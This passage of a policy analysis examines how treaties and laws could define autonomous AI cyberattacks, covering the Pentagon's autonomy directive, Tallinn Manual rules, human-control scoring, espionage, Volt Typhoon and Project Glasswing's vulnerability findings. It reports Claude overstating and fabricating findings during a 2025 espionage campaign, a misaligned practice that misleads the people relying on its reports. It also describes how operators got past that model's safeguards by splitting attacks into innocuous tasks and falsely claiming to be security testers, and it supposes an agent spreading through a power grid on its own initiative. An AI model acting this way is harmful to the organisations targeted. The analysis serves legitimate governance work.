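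That remains an analogy, because the directive's section on scope excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the original version had a similar clause, and linked it to the department's wish to respond quickly to computer threats.

Even if the Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons had covered cyber capabilities, it would not have banned them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither prohibited autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", a person whose consent the system needs before it acts. Instead, it required senior officials to put these weapons through a demanding review, with exemptions. The 2023 text keeps that approach and requires "appropriate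 levels of human judgment over the use of force", with officials deciding what is appropriate for each weapon.

The Pentagon may change the directive's 2023 wording. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over force. Diplomats who borrow the Pentagon's definition of autonomy for a treaty should quote it in full, because the meaning of a reference to the directive would change whenever the Pentagon revised the text.

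### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented attack by an AI agent on real organisations is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

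The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, and the group's own software mainly connected them to Claude.

In a typical intrusion, a person gave Claude a target. Claude mapped the organisation's systems, looked for a vulnerability, wrote an exploit and checked that it would work. It then wrote a report, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tested where they worked. People authorised the use of stolen credentials to move further into the network. Claude then searched databases and sorted what it found by intelligence value, and a person approved what to take.

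Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spends two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works on a database for two to six hours, and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples is between about 1% and 14%, compared with the 10 to 20% of the work that the estimate implies.

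Either way, the percentage of work done by the agent is a poor basis for a legal definition. The few minutes of human work included choosing the victim and deciding to break in, which matter more to responsibility than thousands of network scans. An attacker could also raise the percentage by giving the agent more routine work.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the account. The blog post *Anthropic's AI attack story the big lie* points out that Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, the traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders search their own networks for the same intruder. The account may still be true, but the only source for the split between human and machine work is Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic could also see only what happened through Claude, so its estimate would miss any work the operators did with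 other tools.

The report itself gives a reason to doubt how independent the agent was. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. In 2025, the operators had to check its results, and Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. OpenAI's Astra models have since gone through a whole simulated network without anyone checking their work, so it would be unwise to rely on this obstacle now.

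Anthropic describes the campaign as "largely executed without human intervention", but the operators intervened at every major step. The campaign would probably fall outside SB 53's wording if a few minutes of review count as meaningful oversight. Under the directive's test, it would be semi-autonomous because people selected the organisations. A ban on autonomous attacks under either definition would therefore not cover this campaign, even though it did the most to make people worry about such attacks.

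A rule about capability gives a less certain answer. It depends on whether the operators approved each stage because Claude could not have continued without them or because they wanted to keep control. In the second case, the system could already act autonomously, and the approvals are irrelevant. Running the same framework on a cyber range without the approval steps would show which explanation is right.

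### A hacker with a chat app, and a worm without AI

People also use the word "autonomous" loosely. In July 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe or KnYuan ran an agent built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and directed it through the messaging app Telegram. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that the agent "autonomously" scanned, exploited and compromised systems. But the same entry reports that the autonomous attacks failed because the agent could not get past login checks, and that the hacker's manual attacks with conventional methods succeeded and led to stolen data.

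In this case, a rule against launching autonomous attacks would cover the agent's failed attempts, provided that the hacker's chat messages didn't count as intervention. A rule that also required serious harm would cover nothing the agent did. The successful break-ins were ordinary hacking, which existing criminal law covers. The hacker reportedly chose DeepSeek because Western services had refused the work, so the refusals affected only the choice of supplier.

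Stuxnet raises the opposite difficulty, because it acted alone but contained no modern AI. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Researchers found it in 2010, and it is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The plant had no internet connection, so the worm could not depend on commands from outside. It searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and, when it found one, changed the speed of the centrifuges.

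| Role | GTG-1002 | Stuxnet |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People |
| Choosing the target | People chose the organisations, Claude chose systems inside them | People, when they wrote the code |
| Approving each action | People approved new stages but not single actions | Nobody |
| Watching | People read Claude's reports | Hardly possible inside the plant |
| Being able to stop it | People could withhold the next approval | Mainly through a stop date in the code |

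Humans were less involved during Stuxnet's attack than during GTG-1002's, but Stuxnet's programmers had made all its choices in advance, whereas Claude worked out for itself how to get into networks its operators had never seen. Engineers often call a system like Stuxnet automatic and reserve "autonomous" for one that makes choices its designers did not foresee. A treaty that defined autonomy only as the absence of a human during the attack would cover Stuxnet and much ordinary malware. Limiting the treaty to AI systems would exclude Stuxnet, but the drafters would then have to define AI as well. OpenAI's phrase about a high-level goal would exclude Stuxnet without requiring a definition of AI, because nobody could have given Stuxnet a goal and left it to work out the rest.

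### Scoring human control

A rule could depend on whether people had enough control over an attack, rather than on whether the attack was autonomous. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) tries to quantify "meaningful human control". It covers only weapons that states deploy. Its definition includes a system that selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions, without a person approving the individual engagement as it happens. The definition excludes a system if a human authorises each action against each target.

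They score a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and take a weighted average. The table works this out for Stuxnet.

| Dimension | What earns a full score | Weight | Stuxnet's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | The state has described the system's behaviour across all the conditions of its use | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.150 |
| Predict | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.138 |
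| Override | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.087 |
| Time | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
| Audit | A body outside the unit can review a log of every action | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.44 |

The pass mark depends on the target:

Threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. With π at 0.85, the threshold is 0.595 + 0.28, or 0.875, and Stuxnet fails by a wide margin. For a purely civilian target, such as a hospital, π is 1 and the threshold rises to 0.98.

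The formula comes from two principles of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones, so the more civilian the target, the better the state must understand, predict, time and audit the system. Proportionality forbids attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and in the model it sets the requirement for Override at 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. Both links are stipulations. No court has adopted a ratio of 15, and it isn't obvious why requiring a greater military advantage should also mean requiring a better ability to stop the system.

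An average can also hide a very low score on one dimension. Suppose a government argued that an enrichment plant was almost certainly a military target and put π at 0.2. The threshold would fall to 0.42, and Stuxnet would pass with 0.44, although its Override score is less than a third of the required 0.93. Nayak and colleagues anticipate this and require a check of each dimension as well as the total. That check is more useful than the total, so a treaty could set a minimum for each dimension and leave out the weights.

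Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are illustrative, and so are the scores and the value of R. They applied the model to eleven real operations, which scored between 0.19 and 0.66. All eleven fail at any π above 0.54. The only system that passed was one they invented, a defensive AI with a public legal review, full logs and a working kill switch. It scored 0.91, enough to pass the threshold of 0.875 but not the one for purely civilian targets.

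Even the invented system's pass did not hold up when three instances of a large language model rated it independently, without knowing the original scores. They put it between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold. Their close agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. But the result leaves no dependable example of a system that passes. If no system can, requiring autonomous cyber weapons to reach the threshold amounts to banning them.

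The choice of cases is also debatable. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure for years, has the highest score of the eleven. Microsoft's 2023 account of the group described people working at keyboards, often with stolen credentials, which seems to put it outside the definition. Nayak and colleagues exclude the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid for that reason. The model doesn't help much in deciding whether a system is autonomous, which people have to agree on before they can score how well it is controlled.

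### Keeping the decision to start

In September 2026, two participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security proposed a simpler test. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has run the dialogue with Tsinghua University since 2019. It published the proposals as *Advancing human control of military AI*, with a separate perspective from each country.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks by the US or China on the other's nuclear command, control and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. The reasoning, according to the Reuters report *Autonomous AI threats leave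 US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, published in The Jerusalem Post, is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Sisson's test is easier to apply than a score because it concerns only who decides to start an attack. Once a person has given the order, the AI system could choose the route, the tools and perhaps the individual machines. GTG-1002 would clearly pass, because people started every intrusion. That is acceptable if the worry is that an AI system might begin a war by itself, but checking only the decision to start is too early to address the risk that an attack might spread beyond what its commander intended.

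The word "initiate" is least clear in defence. Jiang describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side interprets the response as an attack and retaliates. The officer who switched on the defensive system months earlier could claim to have authorised whatever it did. Sisson's rule would prevent this only if it required a person to authorise the particular attack, not just give general permission to respond. A defender could still let the system block traffic or disconnect the defender's own machines without asking anyone, since neither acts on the other country's network.

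Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that they don't use identical language to justify different degrees of autonomy. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed on a related principle, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the two governments extended that principle to cyberattacks without defining "control", officers in one country might take it to mean approving each attack, while officers in the other might take it to mean approving a plan that covers many attacks, and both could believe they were complying.

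Even finding the right people to negotiate a definition could take time. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) notes that China has brought AI into its arms-control bureaucracy, while the United States divides responsibility for it among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would be useful even before the two governments agree on what human control means, because one could tell the other that an operation was accidental.

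### Token approvals

If the rule exempts attacks that a human approves, an attacker can evade it by adding an approval that changes nothing. An operator might click "yes" every few minutes without reading, or approve a hundred targets at once.

Weapons experts have made the same complaint about nuclear command. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that a pledge to keep a human in the loop can create an illusion of safety, because operators may trust an AI system too much to question it and errors can pass through several systems before anyone sees them. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) observes that people tend to picture the human overseer as someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged an apparent American missile launch to be a false alarm. The operators of GTG-1002, by contrast, had a few minutes to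 judge hours of work, and they relied on a report by the same agent that had done it.

Requiring approval of every action would not solve this. Anthropic recorded several operations per second at the peak of the campaign. At two per second, an hour of activity produces 7,200 operations, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 20 hours to review them, which nobody would do carefully. Requiring a few approvals at important points, such as before breaking in, moving to a new network or damaging data, would probably give more control than requiring approval of every action.

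A rule could also count an approval only if the approver had the authority to refuse, enough time to review the request, and some evidence other than the agent's own summary. Directive 3000.09 has useful provisions, even though it excludes cyber capabilities. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input. A cyber version could require an agent to stop and ask its operator whenever it reached a network the operator had not named.

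Saltini and Pan would rather regulate results. For nuclear command, they suggest limiting the probability of an accidental launch, for example to less than one in ten million per year, and letting each state decide how to meet that limit. This would be hard to apply to cyberattacks, because estimating such a probability requires a list of the ways the system can fail, and an agent that invents its own methods will also find new ways to fail. They concede that the calculation may be impossible even for nuclear command, which involves far fewer people and machines.

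The objection is strongest against a conduct line. Under a capability line or a release line, testers can see how far the agent gets without a human, so a developer gains nothing by adding an approval button that any user could remove. Token approvals are also mostly a problem with governments and contractors that want to appear compliant. A ransomware gang has no reason to fake human control, since its attack is a crime whether or not a human approves each step.

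### Equally harmful attacks that humans direct

A ban on autonomous attacks also leaves out attacks by people that do just as much damage, such as disabling a hospital's computers. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, for example, people operated the intrusion themselves.

Two of Anthropic's cases show that a more autonomous attack isn't always more harmful. In 2025, before GTG-1002, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in about a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. According to Anthropic, humans were "very much still in the loop" in that operation. GTG-1002 was more autonomous, yet Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The criminal probably counted as directing the attacks under most of the wordings above, so a ban on autonomous attacks would have covered neither operation.

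Jackson and colleagues describe the extortion case in two ways. They write that the criminal "watched as the system autonomously scanned" thousands of network entry points, and a few sentences later they count it as a case in which humans were heavily involved. Both descriptions are fair, because the agent did the scanning by itself and the human directed the campaign. If a court had to choose one, its ruling would depend on which part of the attack it looked at.

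Supporters of the ban can answer that it is meant only to fill a gap, by covering attacks that no person decided on and perhaps no person can stop. Hacking by humans is already a crime in most countries, and states are responsible for what their own armed forces do, with or without AI. This is a good answer if the main fear is loss of control or accidental escalation between states, as it is for Sisson and Jiang, because autonomy is then the right thing to regulate.

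The answer works less well if the main fear is that AI will let more people do more damage. In that case, a novice who approves every step of an expert-level attack is as worrying as an agent that runs alone, and many developers' thresholds reflect this. Microsoft's Critical level, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, covers a model that gives a low-skilled actor "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, and doesn't require the model to act by itself. Google's threshold also concerns uplift, or how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do.

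The Beijing sentence covers only autonomous attacks that cause serious losses. Drafters could drop "autonomously" and cover any serious attack that depends on AI, but the rule would then have to distinguish these from attacks in which a criminal merely used a chatbot to correct some code. Or they could keep the word and accept that the red line covers only one kind of dangerous attack. In that case, they should define "autonomously" by the decisions a person must make, starting with the choice of target and the decision to break in.

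## What counts as a cyberattack

Even a fully autonomous agent crosses the Beijing red line only if it carries out a cyberattack, a term the Beijing statement doesn't define. The term has at least three meanings. In criminal law, the closest equivalent is unauthorised access, which can be as minor as logging in with a colleague's password. In the law of armed conflict, an operation is an attack only if it has violent effects, such as a wrecked generator. In everyday use, the term covers almost any hostile act on a network, from stealing customer records to flooding a website with traffic until it goes offline.

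Criminal statutes mostly avoid the word "cyberattack" and grade specific acts by severity. Britain's Computer Misuse Act sets a maximum of two years in prison for basic unauthorised access, ten for impairing a computer, and life for the most serious damage. The Convention on Cybercrime also treats breaking in, intercepting data, tampering with data and hindering a system as separate offences. Treaty drafters could likewise list the acts they want to forbid. A rule that listed only unauthorised access would be easy to apply, but it would cover every petty intrusion unless it also set a severity threshold.

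California's SB 53 uses the term "cyberattack" in its definition of catastrophic risk but does not define the term. The act mentions cyberattacks alongside conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, so the term presumably covers more than those crimes. A court would have to decide how much more. The question may rarely arise in California, because the act counts only very large harms, but it would arise more often under a treaty with a lower threshold.

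### Damage and loss of function

The most detailed definition comes from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 handbook on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. An international group of experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, and it binds no state. Under Rule 92 of the manual, a cyber operation, whether offensive or defensive, is an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause "injury or death to persons or damage or destruction ..." (quoted in *Protecting Civilians in Cyberspace*, a 2024 lecture by the project's director, Schmitt).

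The rule depends on the effects an attacker should expect, so a failed operation can still be an attack. The harm can also be indirect. Schmitt (2017), in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations*, gives the example of an intruder who makes a dam release its water. If people downstream drown, the operation is an attack even though the dam is intact.

The experts disagreed about whether a system is damaged if it stops working but isn't physically harmed. A majority treated loss of function as damage if it was permanent or took significant repair to reverse. They couldn't agree about an operation that forces the owner to reload the operating system, or one that deletes data a specialised machine needs to do its job. They agreed that a temporary flood of traffic that only annoys people is not an attack.

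Most of them also thought that data is not an "object", because nobody can see or touch it. Erasing a country's pension records would then not be an attack in itself, a result the minority objected to. Gill (2021), in *International humanitarian law applied to cyber-warfare*, adds that an attacker might also be able to wipe out or lock property records and bank accounts without it counting as an attack in law.

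Governments disagree in much the same way. *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, from the Tallinn centre CCDCOE, lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among those that require physical damage. France also counts stopping a system from providing its service, even temporarily, if the victim has to repair or reinstall something. Costa Rica counts any disabling of a system, reversible or not, and names ransomware as an example.

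Suppose an agent scrambles a bank's records during a war. The bank has to reinstall its software, but nobody is hurt and no machine breaks. Israel would not call this an attack, France and Costa Rica would, and the Tallinn experts would be split. The Israeli reading is too narrow for a red line meant to prevent serious financial losses, because a bank can lose a lot of money without any machine breaking. Drafters who start from the Tallinn Manual's Rule 92 should therefore add loss of function, and say whether a loss that the victim can reverse counts.

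To avoid this problem, Schmitt proposed in a 2024 lecture that states promise not to interfere with essential civilian services, whether by disabling equipment or by altering data. Each state would decide which of its services are essential. The test would then be whether a service was impaired rather than whether something was damaged, which is closer to what the public would care about.

Rule 92 also applies only during an armed conflict. Gill observed in 2021 that no cyber operation had ever started one by itself, so the rule does not cover a ransomware gang in peacetime. A treaty could borrow the rule's wording but would have to state that the prohibition also applies in peacetime.

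The treaty should also distinguish its term from "armed attack", which under the UN Charter gives a state the right to defend itself by force. An operation can be an attack under Rule 92 without being an armed attack. If a treaty called data theft a cyberattack, a victim state might argue that it could respond with military force. Drafters could avoid this by using a different term, such as "prohibited cyber operation".

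### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose someone uses an AI agent to cut off power to a utility's customers. The agent finds a flaw in a copy of the utility's remote-login software on its operator's machine. It writes an exploit and tests it on the copy, then uses it to break into the utility's real server. To stay hidden, it creates a spare account and deletes the log entries that would reveal it. It copies network diagrams and passwords, gains access to the control room's computers, switches off the power, and wipes the computers that engineers would use to restore it.

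| Stage | Unauthorised access | Rule 92, majority view | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw in a private copy | No | No | No |
| Writing and testing the exploit on the copy | No, but some laws restrict making hacking tools | No | Rarely |
| Getting into the company's server | Yes | No | Usually |
| Staying hidden | Yes | No | Usually |
| Copying data | Yes | No | Usually |
| Switching off the power and wiping computers | Yes | Yes, if something breaks or needs significant repair | Yes |

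The access definition applies once the agent enters the server, but Rule 92 usually doesn't apply until the power goes out. Because Rule 92 refers to expected harm, it could apply a little earlier, for example if the agent installs a program set to destroy equipment a week later. Most of a long intrusion still meets only the access definition, as do the cases that governments argue about most.

### Espionage

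International law has no general ban on spying that stops at copying data. Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, quoted in a law journal article by Jensen (2017), peacetime cyber espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", though the method might. The manual defines such espionage as using cyber capabilities secretly or under false pretences to gather, or try to gather, information.

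The experts disagreed about which methods of spying break international law. Most thought that copying data remotely breaks no international rule, while a few thought it could become unlawful if it was severe enough. A majority thought that an agent of the spying state would violate sovereignty by entering the target country and plugging a USB stick into a government computer. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* points out that the target state's own law usually forbids the spying, so a spy can commit a crime without their government breaching international law.

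The best argument for including espionage in the red line is that espionage and sabotage involve the same steps until the last one. An agent that can reach a ministry's database and copy it can usually delete it too. A victim who finds an intruder partway through can't tell whether it is there to spy or to sabotage. Leaving espionage out would also exclude GTG-1002, the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, even if the AI system had chosen every target itself.

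States spy on each other, and many have laws that authorise it, so they are unlikely to sign a treaty that forbids it. According to CCDCOE's collection of national positions, France says most of its forces' cyber operations mainly gather information and fall below the threshold of attack. Germany and Costa Rica define attack broadly, but both exclude breaking into a network and copying data. Pakistan, by contrast, would outlaw the use of cyber weapons that undermine the confidentiality of critical civilian infrastructure, which could cover spying on a bank or a telephone network.

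The importance of excluding espionage depends on where the rule applies. Under a capability line or a release line, the exclusion makes little difference, because a model that can carry out an expert espionage campaign already has most of the skills for sabotage, though disrupting industrial equipment takes extra knowledge. Under a conduct line, major powers probably won't sign without the exclusion. It could cover only intelligence gathering by states, so that a criminal who uses an agent to steal a company's data would not be exempt.

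### The 2015 understanding on commercial spying

The American and Chinese governments once agreed to give up part of their spying. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge covered stealing a fighter jet's design so that a state-owned company could sell a cheaper copy abroad, but not stealing it for the air force.

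General international law does not distinguish economic espionage from other spying. CCDCOE notes that a UN expert group's 2015 report on responsible state behaviour included no norm against economic espionage, and that several scholars see no legal difference between it and other spying. The two presidents therefore made a new commitment, but only a political one.

The pledge seemed to work at first. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by China-based groups had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge was announced, and FireEye also pointed to military reforms in China and to American pressure. Some groups may also have become harder to detect. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long campaign of theft from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry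 of State Security, and American officials accused Beijing of breaking the pledge. China denied the accusations.

The pledge's wording made such disputes likely. An investigator can sometimes show who copied a file, but whether the copying broke the pledge depended on why they did it and who would profit, and the evidence for that may be in a ministry's internal records. One theft can also serve both an air force and an exporter. A red line on AI attacks would be easier to check if it depended on what the agent did to the victim's systems.

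### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is a harder case because the group didn't destroy anything and doesn't seem to have been after secrets. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. They judged that it was gaining access so that it could disrupt these services in a crisis, a practice specialists call prepositioning. They based this partly on the targets, which made little sense for ordinary spying. Nayak and colleagues observe that the group kept its access for at least five years without triggering any international mechanism.

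The group broke the law on unauthorised access when it first logged in. It has probably not carried out an attack under Rule 92, since having access to a water company's computers isn't the same as damaging them. But waiting for damage would defeat the purpose of a red line, because the damaging operation could take minutes and might come after years in which somebody could have objected.

A ban on installing anything that can disrupt a system would miss much of Volt Typhoon's activity, because the group relied heavily on administrative tools already present in its victims' networks. A rule based on the intruder's intent would repeat the weakness of the 2015 pledge. It would be easier to apply a rule against unauthorised access to the control systems of certain services, whatever the purpose, but China and other governments would lose some intelligence. The New York Times reported in 2019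 that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid.

AI adds another reason to count prepositioning as an attack. If "attack" means only the final disruption, a rule that a human must order every attack would not cover gaining access beforehand. An agent could spread through a rival's power grid for years on its own initiative, and a person would have to approve only the last command. If the rival discovered the agent, it might act before finding out whether anyone had approved that command.

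### Finding flaws without using them

Vulnerability discovery comes at the start of an intrusion and harms nobody by itself. The largest test so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes Mythos as a general-purpose model that Anthropic chose not to release on 7 April because of its skill in security research. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

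Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the project's first participants, about 50 organisations, had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using an older Claude model on an earlier version.

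Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often depends on volunteer maintainers. The table shows the status of the most serious findings as of May.

| Step | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
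| Reported to maintainers, some without a full check | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Nine in ten of the assessed findings were real, but only one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic reported an average time to patch of two weeks. That figure presumably covers only patched flaws, so the average would be longer if it included the rest. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that most of the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public still remained, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

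By November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings of all severities, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

The ratio probably makes the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that the record covers only open-source software, so it omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Many of the findings may also never have reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) stated in October that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, so part of the delay comes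 from checking findings before anyone can start on a patch.

Companies can repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code, companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' dependence on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

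### Outpacing the patches

One of the three minimum cases in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is zero-day discovery and exploitation that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". The Call doesn't specify what to measure, which could be the number of flaws, the time it takes to exploit them, or the damage attackers do before a fix arrives.

Counting flaws gives the most alarming result. By VulnCheck's figures, Anthropic recorded about 800 new findings for every new fix between September and November. But such a count includes duplicates and unchecked findings. It would also penalise defenders, because the volunteers fall further behind on fixes as Glasswing's participants report more flaws, so a defensive project would push its own model over the red line.

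Time is a better measure. Suppose a model needs one day to turn a new flaw into a working exploit, the maintainer needs 14 days to write a patch, and most users need another 30 to install it. If the attacker and the maintainer start on the same day, the exploit works on most machines for about 43 days. To cut that to a week, the maintainer and the users would have to be about six times as fast.

Every successful zero-day exploit outpaces patching, because by definition no fix exists yet. The word "systematically" in the clause therefore has to separate a dangerous capability from one lucky find. Testers could give the model a week on each of 50 widely used programs and count how often it produced a working exploit before a typical patch would have reached most users. If it did so for half of them, the model would cross the red line. These numbers are illustrative, but without a numerical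 threshold the clause doesn't distinguish Mythos from a talented human researcher.

Counting real attacks would avoid these difficulties, but it can't give warning before an attack happens. VulnCheck linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This is good evidence that a flaw can become public without a wave of attacks. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if criminals had the model, because in Glasswing the people who found the flaws wanted them repaired.

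The clause also joins "discovery" to "exploitation", which can mean either writing an exploit or using one. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. Nobody had used the exploit against a bank, and Anthropic reported the flaw to the maintainers, who fixed it. Researchers often write such exploits to prove that a flaw is real, so the clause should refer to using an exploit on somebody else's system. The ability to write exploits would still matter in deciding whether to release a model.

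The Global Call would ban only "uncontrolled release", so it would probably have allowed Glasswing regardless of the measure used. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies, would join once they met Anthropic's security requirements. A developer can supervise 200 organisations fairly closely. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and at that scale some users will almost certainly be attackers or have their accounts stolen by attackers.

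## How much harm, in lives and money

An attack crosses the Beijing red line only if it results in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This condition is a severity threshold, the amount of harm above which a rule applies. It keeps a rule about catastrophes from covering minor attacks, such as the theft of a single password. The type of harm chosen for the threshold also shows what the drafters fear most. For example, a threshold measured in deaths would cover an attack that poisoned a city's water, but not one that emptied its residents' bank accounts.

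The IDAIS participants gave no figure. The nearest thing to a worked-out version of their phrase is in American bills and laws.

### The American figures

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (2024), defined "critical harm" from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It didn't specify how many casualties. The harm counted only if the model carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it. A separate clause applied the same thresholds to harm to any target if the model acted with limited human oversight and a human who did the same would have committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

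A year later Newsom signed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. It addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a "single incident", such as a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

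The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

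| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million of damage | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Causation | The model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's use, storage or release of the model causes or materially enables the harm | The developer's work on the model materially contributes to the harm |
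| Counting | One attack or a series, for critical infrastructure | No rule | A single incident |
| Autonomy | Limited human oversight, but not necessary for attacks on critical infrastructure | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Release | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |

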